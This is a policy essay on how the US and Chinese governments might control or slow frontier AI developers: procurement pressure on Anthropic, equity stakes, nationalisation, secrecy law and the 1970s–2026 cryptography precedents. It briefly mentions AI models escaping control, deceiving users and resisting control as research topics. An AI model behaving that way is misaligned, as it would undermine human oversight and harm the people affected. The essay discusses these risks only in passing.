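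On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, so Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one.

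*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that armed forces cannot plan properly if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a fair reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why a company that makes parts for the Pentagon should be unable to use Claude in its unrelated civilian business.

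In court, the government's lawyers described the California designation as much narrower than Hegseth's public order. They said contractors could still use Claude for other work, and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The government can use its buying power to punish a developer without owning any of it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms, and the armed forces lost a supplier. Such pressure works best on a company that cannot afford to lose the government as a customer.

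### Equity stakes

A government that owns shares in a developer receives part of its profits and perhaps some votes. In early June 2026 President Trump said that the United States might acquire stakes in AI companies and that these "could be given to the American public". On 10 June he announced plans to meet 12 or 15 executives to discuss the idea. The *Financial Times* reported on 2 July that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company to ease political pressure. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 50% stakes in the large AI companies.

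The government needs no special power to accept shares that a company gives it. If it had to buy them, Congress would have to provide the money. The Pentagon's entire budget request for Defense Production Act programmes in the 2027 financial year was about $30.4 billion, much less than the price of a 5% stake in OpenAI. Taking shares from an unwilling company would require a law and compensation for the owners.

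The rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. In 2025 the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but without a seat on the board. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government received a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, but no ordinary shares. It has since used this veto to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A golden share in OpenAI could let the government veto a training run or a release even if it owned almost none of the company, whereas five per cent of the ordinary shares would give it very little say over what the company trained.

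An equity stake also gives the government a financial interest in the company's growth. Ordering a halt would reduce the value of the public's shares and of any dividend politicians had promised voters. Techdirt objects that a company might hand over shares to avoid political attacks. Competitors that had given no shares would then have reason to doubt that the government would regulate everyone equally. If the aim is only to share AI's profits, a tax would raise the money without making the regulator a part-owner.

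### Full takeover and compensation

A full owner can decide what a laboratory trains, who may use its models and whether it stays open. The US government would almost certainly need an act of Congress to take full ownership. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A military draft law from 1948 still lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but its wording about plants and materials fits an AI company poorly.

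In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The requisition power still existed then, but his administration considered its procedures too slow and relied on the president's general powers instead. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI companies, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation". This is normally the market value when the property is taken, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. At 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would together cost more than $1.8 trillion. The price might fall before the taking if investors expected it, and the owners would then argue in court that the government had caused the fall. An order to stop training is much cheaper for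 the government, since courts seldom require compensation for rules that only limit what an owner may do.

The purchase price is only part of the cost of nationalising an AI company, because the company would still owe its suppliers the money it had committed to spend. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue from customers might cover much of this over time, but it would end if the government stopped sales on safety grounds.

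The government could instead take only the weights, code and equipment and leave the contracts with the old company. It would then need somewhere to run the models, because Anthropic's suppliers own much of the computing power it uses. The government could also cancel the contracts and pay damages. Even a temporary seizure can leave the government with a company's losses. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government bear operating losses from a coal mine it had seized and run during a wartime labour dispute.

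A government might spend less by taking temporary control of an AI company than by buying it. The US government ran the country's railways from December 1917 to March 1920, paid their owners an annual sum based on past earnings, and then handed them back. A similar arrangement would let a state direct an AI company through an emergency without paying for all its shares. Even if the state bought the model weights, it would still have to persuade the staff to stay, since it cannot oblige researchers to work for it. Google's models would be harder to take over because they are part of a company that also sells advertising, phones and cloud services. Separating them from the rest of the business would take time and probably many lawsuits.

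### How China steers its laboratories

The Chinese government has far more power over private companies than the US government does, so it has less need to seize them. Officials can restrict a company's use of data, subject it to a cybersecurity review, give it informal instructions or require it to register its models. They can also decide which laboratories get state computing power and government contracts. The Cairo Review calls this state steering. The agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies has encouraged them to build more computing capacity and support AI projects across industry, so private developers increasingly depend on infrastructure that the state controls. Meanwhile, a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of China's economy.

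China's leaders want AI throughout industry and public services, and the laboratories that can provide it depend on young engineers, commercial customers and open research. If the state seized a laboratory, its best researchers might leave, and those who stayed might spend more time answering to officials. The laboratory could fall behind its rivals even with privileged access to state computers. Other founders would also learn that they could lose their companies if they succeeded. Tight state control without ownership carries some of the same risks, and The Cairo Review predicts that China's controls will gradually become too heavy.

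Beijing might take harder measures if an indispensable laboratory resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It might also act if American developers crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on companies whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licences, more party officials inside the company and compulsory access to its models, and take formal ownership last.

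If Beijing decided to limit training, steering would let it enforce the decision through the computing power and permissions it already hands out. But it built these controls to speed up the use of AI as well as to contain its dangers. A foreign government would also struggle to tell whether a private laboratory had stopped or had moved its work to a state computing centre.

### Arguments over public ownership

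*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) makes a case for public ownership that does not depend on fear of AI. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, start from the possibility that the companies will never make enough money, because frontier models are expensive to train and soon out of date, and competitors give away similar ones. They propose turning the companies into public agencies if investors give up on them. Research would go to something like the US national laboratories, with oversight from Congress, and data centres would run as regulated utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

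Buying the companies after a collapse would answer much of the objection about cost. The shares would be cheap, and American bankruptcy law lets a failed company drop contracts it cannot afford, so the government could acquire the research without most of the spending commitments. The suppliers would bear much of the loss. But the plan depends on a collapse that had not happened by late 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, though its revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. If these companies become highly profitable, Schneier and Sanders's argument for buying them would not apply.

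Pay would also be a problem. Schneier and Sanders want salaries in line with the civil service and accept that some researchers will leave. The public laboratory would lose them to any private company that could still pay more. That loss would matter more if the aim is to control the most advanced research than if it is to provide useful models to the public.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes seizing AI companies while they are still worth a great deal and paying their owners nothing, to avoid repeating France's nationalisations of the 1980s, when the state paid shareholders large sums. Ackerman, a national-security journalist, sees this as a matter of sovereignty because a handful of executives control a technology that they expect to eliminate white-collar jobs and that some of their own researchers think could cause human extinction.

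Ackerman proposes nationalising the companies under the Defense Production Act, but this does not work legally, because the Act has had no requisition power since 1953 and no ordinary law can override the Fifth Amendment's requirement to pay for seized property. His argument for public control is stronger than his plan, since the argument does not depend on the companies going bankrupt. However, he objects to the companies' growing role in the security services. Nationalisation could bring the two closer together, so he would need a way to keep the seized laboratories out of military control.

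Thierer opposes all these forms of state ownership, including small equity stakes. He argues that officials would choose which companies and methods to support, and that companies would put more effort into pleasing politicians than into competing. His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes until the 1980s. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran it under President Carter, concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that abolishing it was the only effective remedy. Thierer would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulations.

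The board regulated private airlines but owned none, so the example counts against licensing as much as against public ownership. Thierer's case is most convincing for commercial products, where several companies trying different things usually serve customers better than a single agency. It is weaker for dangerous research, because competition gives each company a reason to finish first, and a model that escapes control may harm people who never bought it.

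A full takeover seems the least likely of these outcomes. The leading companies have trillions of dollars behind them and many customers and employees, and American officials generally believe that private competition has put the country ahead. The government can also get most of what it wants through access, contracts and restrictions on release. The Cairo Review predicts a system like the defence industry, with private owners, classified projects, security clearances and priority for the government in a crisis. It suggests that Washington could go further if a model clearly crossed a dangerous threshold, officials learned of a major advance too late, the military came to depend on AI, or China made a breakthrough.

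### Would a state slow the work or race harder?

State ownership would remove some of the reasons to hurry. A public laboratory has no investors waiting for a return, and it doesn't have to release a model because a competitor is about to. If one agency owned several laboratories, it could order them to stop racing each other. Schneier and Sanders think this could also limit the resources spent on training, since rival companies now run very similar projects. Even the bureaucracy that Thierer warns about would suit people who want AI research to slow down.

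However, pooling could have the opposite effect. A government that merged three laboratories could use all their chips for one training run, larger than any of them could have done alone, and their researchers would no longer keep methods secret from one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government-led project of this kind in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and supported it as a way to stay ahead of China.

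The events of 2026 suggest that the present US government would use more control mainly to speed up AI development. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep. The June executive order aimed at "global AI dominance", though it also included an offer to test models for dangers. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which would give it a reason to want the next version. The main evidence on the other side is the Fable 5 restriction, but it was temporary and limited who could use a model, not how capable models could become.

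Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. The US government has owned their production since 1946, and by 1967 it had more than 31,000 warheads. Rivalry with the Soviet Union, not corporate profit, was the main reason. But government ownership also made it simple to stop testing. When the United States suspended nuclear tests in 1992, it had no shareholders to compensate, and it has not carried out a nuclear explosion since. The suspension came after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had declared its own moratorium.

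State control makes a halt easier to carry out but gives leaders little reason to order one. Leaders who believe a rival is close behind will probably use that control to speed up research instead. They might still stop after an accident that frightened them more than the rival did, or after an agreement that bound both sides.

A takeover could make such an agreement harder to reach. Chinese analysts already read the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the military use of AI. Many American analysts regard China's private laboratories as effectively state projects. If either country formally nationalised its developers, the other would probably see this as the start of a weapons programme and respond in kind. To make a peaceful purpose believable, the first country would need to invite the other to talks immediately or place the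 laboratories under a civilian agency.

### The danger of concentrated power

Nationalisation would put the most capable models under the same leaders as the army, the police and the tax authorities. Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, warns that "a government monopoly on advanced AI" would let officials distort knowledge as well as censor it. Officials could make a public model favour their party in its answers, or use it to search citizens' messages for critics. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who attacked Amodei's plan, has also warned against nationalisation, even though the administration has taken stakes in about a dozen companies.

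Private ownership gives some protection because an owner can refuse the government's demands. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, sued the government and won one of its two cases, though a company in a weaker position might have given in. The director of a government laboratory could also object to an order, but would normally have to carry it out or resign. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers or officials sometimes refuse unlawful ones. AI systems that could do their work might remove this check.

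Private companies already hold concentrated power, and the public cannot vote out their chief executives. Schneier and Sanders argue that elected representatives would supervise a public laboratory and that its models could be open to inspection. Such oversight works for a civilian service but much less well for a laboratory that builds weapons or hacking tools, because the government would keep most of that laboratory's research secret, and members of Congress without access could hardly judge it.

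Keeping several laboratories under separate management would reduce the danger, though it would bring back some of the rivalry that a takeover was meant to end. Congress could also limit what any government does with AI. Rozenshtein argues that the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed largely because Congress had set no rules for military AI. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind public laboratories as well as private suppliers, and it would not depend on a supplier being willing to refuse such uses.

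## Making AI research secret

A secrecy law controls what researchers may tell others, and usually leaves them free to continue the research. Most official secrets in the United States come from ordinary classification, in which an official decides that releasing information would damage national security and marks it secret. The information must belong to the government, come from work done for it or be under its control. Officials can therefore classify an AI project that the Pentagon pays for, but not the training methods a company developed independently with its own money.

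Two statutes go further and apply to private citizens' ideas. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications. A secrecy law for AI would probably borrow from one or both.

### Nuclear information that is born secret

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The Act moved the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. A new Act in 1954 added weapon design to the category.

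Restricted Data is born secret, so the government's main decision is whether to release it. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, points out that people can create it without working for the government or seeing any official secret. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would not have broken any secrecy rule, but could not show it to anyone who lacked clearance and might have no right to keep the notes. It is a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the Act.

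In practice, the rule is less automatic, because regulations from 1998 require the energy secretary or the deputy secretary to decide personally whether privately produced information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

An early draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic science open and restricted only technical know-how. Congress found the two hard to separate, and one witness told senators that they "run into one another in indescribable confusion". The final Act therefore covered nearly everything. AI research would be at least as hard to divide. A paper on training models more cheaply contains both science and practical instructions, and it helps people building a translation program as much as people building a hacking tool.

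An exception for new ways of separating isotopes, the step that produces bomb material, might suit AI better. In most cases, researchers could work openly on a new method until it showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. An AI law could similarly leave research open until a method passed some measured level of performance. But researchers would have to recognise that point themselves and stop discussing their work just as the results became interesting. By then, they might already have published most of the method.

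Congress loosened the nuclear secrecy rules in 1954, when American companies wanted to build power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Before then, officials could release only information that would not harm national security. The new law let them release information if the risk was not "undue", and required them to keep reviewing what remained secret. Commercial pressure would start much earlier with AI, because companies already sell the technology to the public.

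### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions of every kind, but only if someone applies for a patent. An application must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so publishing the application could help an enemy. The US government issued secrecy orders during both world wars, and the 1951 Act let it continue in peacetime.

Staff at the Patent Office screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the armed forces or another agency. If the head of that agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). It withholds the patent and keeps the application unpublished. The inventor, and anyone else who knows about the invention, must keep it secret or risk a $10,000 fine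 and two years in prison. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

An inventor can petition to have the secrecy order lifted, but the Patent Office passes the request to the relevant defence agency. If the petition is refused, the inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary. The Patent Office expects only about five such petitions a year. Inventors can also claim compensation, but they have to prove a loss on something they may never have been able to sell. In 1980 a congressional committee concluded that this right was "more illusory than real" (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

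According to Patent Office figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity* (Aftergood), 6,471 secrecy orders were in force in September 2024. Over the preceding year, the office had imposed 356 new orders, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new orders. None applied to private inventors, meaning people who neither work for the government nor hold a government contract, compared with 21, 29, 1 and 25 in the four previous years. For the 2025 financial year, *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors, but does not cite an official document.

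These numbers are small compared with the about 600,000 applications the office receives each year, a figure from IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Even in 2024, only about one application in 1,700 led to an order.

The Act would be a weak tool against AI research. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never sends it to the Patent Office, so no order can apply. Researchers who want credit for a method often post a paper online as soon as it is finished. US patent law lets them apply up to a year after publishing, when an order can no longer make the method secret. Nestor argues that changes in 2013 made such early disclosure easier.

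### When a model reveals nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. A chatbot's explanation of how to build a nuclear bomb could count as Restricted Data even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would hold the developer liable. The energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also issue a subpoena to examine a model's outputs.

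The law could apply differently if the developer publishes the model's weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would be secret. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove such filters. Zhang and Henderson therefore suggest that the weights themselves might be born secret if users could extract the nuclear information from them. Publishing the weights could then break the law even if nobody had yet asked the model a question.

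Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had the necessary intent or reason to expect harm. Companies have made this easier by warning publicly that their models might soon help people build weapons. But a developer that had tested its model and found nothing could say it had no reason to expect such a leak. No court has decided how the Act applies to a model. The energy secretary would also first have to make the personal decision that the regulations require for private information.

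Even on a broad reading, the Act covers only nuclear information. It would not stop a company from publishing a better training algorithm, or from releasing a model that helps with biological weapons but not nuclear ones. Export controls already restrict some AI technology, though much academic research falls outside them. Congress would need to pass a new statute to make general AI research secret wherever it takes place.

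### Prior restraint and *The Progressive*

The First Amendment would be the main legal obstacle to such a statute. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders forbidding publication, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. One of the opinions in that case set the test lawyers now use, which allows a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

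A court has applied the born-secret rule to a publisher only once. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no access to classified documents, had interviewed scientists and government employees and combined their answers with published material. The government accepted that much of this was public, but argued that nobody had explained some of the ideas together before. Judge Robert Warren, in Wisconsin, reluctantly granted an injunction against publication.

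The magazine appealed, but before a higher court could rule, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped its case. The injunction shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the subject is an enormously powerful weapon. But it doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule. The injunction also failed to keep the information secret, because it applied to one magazine while other people could work out or obtain the same facts.

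Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would treat an order against publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. The legal problem would arise when officials went to court to stop publication, not when they labelled a paper secret. Officials could instead prosecute the author after publication, but by then other researchers would have read the paper, and a trial might reveal more secrets.

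Mark and Scher support secrecy for dangerous AI research, so they have no motive to exaggerate how hard it is to impose. They point out that the government could show a judge what a hydrogen bomb does, while in September 2025 nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Mythos's hacking ability has since strengthened the evidence of danger, but it shows only what a finished model can do. A paper on a cheaper way to train models would be several steps from any particular harm, and most of its readers would use it for ordinary products. A paper would probably not meet the 1971 test unless it described something close to a working weapon.

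Patent secrecy orders raise the same constitutional question. The Federation of American Scientists calls such orders on private inventors "constitutionally suspect" for this reason. Courts have rarely had to decide the question, partly because there are so few orders. Nestor adds that inventors have trouble getting a hearing while an order is in force, and may lose the right to sue once the government lifts it. The survival of the 1951 Act is therefore poor evidence that a much larger system for AI would survive too.

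The government can avoid much of this problem by making secrecy a condition of a contract or a security clearance, since courts usually enforce such promises. If the leading developers accepted classified contracts, those terms would bind their staff. University researchers and other companies that had not signed such agreements could still publish what they discovered independently.

### Algorithms, weights and the First Amendment

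The First Amendment may protect a description of how to train a model more strongly than the trained model itself. People write training algorithms, read them, criticise them and teach them to students. In a 1990s encryption case, judges treated source code as speech when a researcher used it in this way. Mark and Scher expect the same protection for AI algorithms, at least in academic work. Code that a company uses only in its products might receive less protection.

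Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn the developer's opinions. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that a model's whole purpose is to produce language. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment protects software or the text that models generate.

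If Mark and Scher are right, the government could more easily block the release of a model than the publication of a paper explaining how to build it. Even if weights did count as speech, a licensing system with clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than a ban on publishing research. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. A court might accept a similar argument for restricting the release of a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons.

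The Constitution makes it harder to keep research methods secret than model weights, which would be a problem for a government trying to slow AI development. Keeping one set of weights secret denies outsiders that model, but a published method can help them train many more, so the method is probably the more valuable secret over several years.

### Why Congress would have to act

A president could not make private AI research secret by telling an existing agency to classify it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to give clear permission before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to reject a plan that would have moved American electricity generation away from coal. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency currently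 has the necessary authority over AI research. They consider the Defense Production Act a poor substitute, for much the same reasons that it is unsuitable for ordering a halt.

The new statute would also have to let the agency act quickly. Under normal procedures, White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a major draft rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Getting approval to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days. Rules on military matters can skip some of these steps, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI secrecy rules from more of them.

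Even if the government acted quickly, it would still have to tell researchers what they may not publish. A detailed public list of forbidden topics would show foreign laboratories where to look, but if the list were secret, researchers could break the law without knowing it. The Patent Office keeps its list secret. The last readable version dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats, and the government has blacked out almost all of a later one. Inventors at least don't have to keep quiet until they receive an order. Under a born-secret rule for AI, a student would have to guess whether a result was secret before emailing it to a friend, which could deter a great deal of harmless work.

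### Does secrecy slow the work?

Secrecy can slow a rival that has not yet made the same discovery. Leo Szilard and other physicists in the United States held back some of their papers in 1940, before the country had any official rules on nuclear secrecy. One paper reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities. Quist thinks publishing the American result might have changed the course of the German programme.

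But a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing articles on the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. AI laboratories would also risk revealing secret work if they suddenly stopped publishing on a whole line of research.

The Americans built the atomic bomb in a few years under extreme secrecy, though the secrecy may have slowed them down. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that keeping scientists in separate groups that could not share information had hidden a practical route to the bomb from them. He thought they could otherwise have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. Szilard was a strong critic of the system and nobody can test his claim, but Quist also accepts that the rules caused a significant delay in at least one case. Some scientists deliberately broke the rules to keep the work moving. A government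 that wanted an AI laboratory to succeed would presumably relax its internal rules if they caused serious delays.

In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop research it had permitted on gas centrifuges, which are machines for enriching uranium. All four complied. They depended on the commission for access to information and were unlikely to build a business without its approval. Frontier AI developers have their own methods, staff and customers, so they would lose much more by complying with a similar request. European governments were also free to develop centrifuges, and Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later did so together.

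*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023), a study of patent secrecy in the Second World War, provides the best evidence on the wider effects. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during the war and lifted them together at the end. Inventions from early in the war had therefore often been secret for years, but those from 1945 for only a few months. This let Gross, an economist, compare what happened to inventions and companies after different periods of secrecy.

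Companies that received secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. The orders also made inventions harder to sell and reduced the later work that built on them. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the study, secret inventions filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940. Citations are only a rough measure of influence because they miss unpatented work. Even so, Gross found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

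Most governments would see the lost inventions as a drawback of secrecy, but for a government that wants to slow AI they are part of the aim. However, Gross's results are mainly about what happens when outsiders cannot build on an invention. A cleared laboratory could still build on its own secrets and on everything that others published. If the cleared laboratories are already far ahead, secrecy might slow everyone except the developers closest to a dangerous model. The wartime orders also lasted only a few years and applied to an industry that relied on patents far more than AI developers do.

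### Who loses access

US security clearances require citizenship, with rare exceptions, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. If the government classified the companies' main research, the companies would have to move these people to other work or let them go. Some would take their skills and what they remembered of the research to a foreign competitor, and a useful training method can be short enough to explain in a conversation. A government might reduce this loss by classifying only a few projects, but that would leave most research open.

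Independent evaluators would need clearances too, and permission to publish what they found. The government could grant both, but it could also withdraw them from an evaluator whose report embarrassed it. Outsiders would have no way to check the evaluator's work. University researchers who study how models deceive their users or resist control would have to rely on older or weaker models, whose faults may differ from those of the secret ones.

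Secrecy can also keep safety information from people inside a project who need it. At a wartime plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, staff handled solutions of enriched uranium that could start a chain reaction if too much collected in one place. A scientist visiting from Los Alamos persuaded them to use a larger safety margin, and strict separation between the sites would have prevented that conversation. One account held that the staff learned of the danger only through this chance visit. Quist treats that account cautiously, because the staff seem to have known about the risk already, and later measurements showed that their equipment would have been safe.

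A law could try to keep safety research open while restricting work that makes models more capable. It would face the same problem that defeated the 1946 draft. A method for finding out why a model fails can also help engineers make it more capable, and a convincing warning about a dangerous ability may have to explain how to produce it. Officials would have to decide case by case, and they would probably fear releasing something dangerous more than delaying something useful.

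Secrecy would be most useful alongside a limit on training compute. If better methods spread more slowly, fewer developers could reach a dangerous capability while staying under the limit. Without a limit, secrecy would mostly protect the leaders' advantage. Secrecy would also make it harder for other countries to check whether laboratories had stopped their research. The Atomic Energy Act lets officials declassify information for purposes such as verifying arms-control treaties. An AI secrecy law would need a similar provision if the government wanted to convince a rival that it was keeping to a halt.

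## Secrecy tried on cryptography, from the 1970s to 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. The US government has probably tried harder to restrict research in it than in any other civilian field except nuclear physics. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, dominated advanced cryptographic work in the United States until the mid-1970s. By then banks and computer companies needed encryption too, and university researchers had begun to publish on the subject.

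### Academic papers and export licences

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published a way for people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The following year an NSA employee, who claimed to be acting as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that discussing such work at international meetings might break arms export law. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers and spoke at the next meeting anyway. In 1978 the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one of them by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. The office lifted both orders within months, after a public outcry.

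Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried to reach an agreement with the universities. In 1981 a study group made up mostly of academics proposed that researchers send the agency their papers on cryptography before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse and publish anyway. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in papers, but open research kept growing. The agency funded little of it and had no say over papers written abroad.

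United States export law treated encryption as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad needed a government licence, and officials counted posting source code on the internet as an export. In the early 1990s, companies could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were very short. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in about eight days by trying possible keys on a network of ordinary computers. American companies complained that they were losing business to foreign companies, which could sell stronger products.

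The controls also failed to keep programs inside the country. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991, and people abroad copied it. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and brought no charges. Supporters later exported the source code legally as printed books, which the rules exempted, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

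In *Bernstein v. United States*, judges treated source code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its code, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Bernstein therefore got most of what he wanted, but the case left no binding precedent for AI researchers to rely on.

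For several years, the export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products because their makers had foreign sales to lose. The controls had much less effect on people who studied cryptography or gave their programs away.

### The pause of 2026

Castro (2026), of the Washington technology think tank ITIF, observes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the best code-breakers once worked for the government but are increasingly AI systems built in Silicon Valley. As a result, the NSA had to deal with a small group of companies, whereas in 1980 it had faced a whole academic field.

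*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results and use them for its own code-breaking.

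VandeHei, who runs the news site Axios, did not name the people who told him this. The Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) relies on two people who also wanted to stay anonymous. Both said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Google's had practically stopped in November. Only one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

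On 30 November the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). On 3 December the *New York Times* attributed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA. The next day the *Financial Times* reported that the agency wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with it, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by a University of Michigan cryptographer.

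Meanwhile, on 2 December, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices had publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The announcement did not identify the discoveries, but the price of bitcoin fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla brought forward their own move to newer encryption.

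In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those their own staff use, from helping to develop new attacks. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, but they did not mention a pause.

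The public record therefore establishes the discoveries, the secrecy around them and the government's involvement. The request to stop and the dates of the pauses rest on anonymous sources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, goes too far in writing that Reuters confirmed the pause at all three companies, since Reuters had only the word of two unnamed people and VandeHei reported on the same day that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The request itself very probably happened, because several news organisations reported it within a few days and it fits what the companies have admitted.

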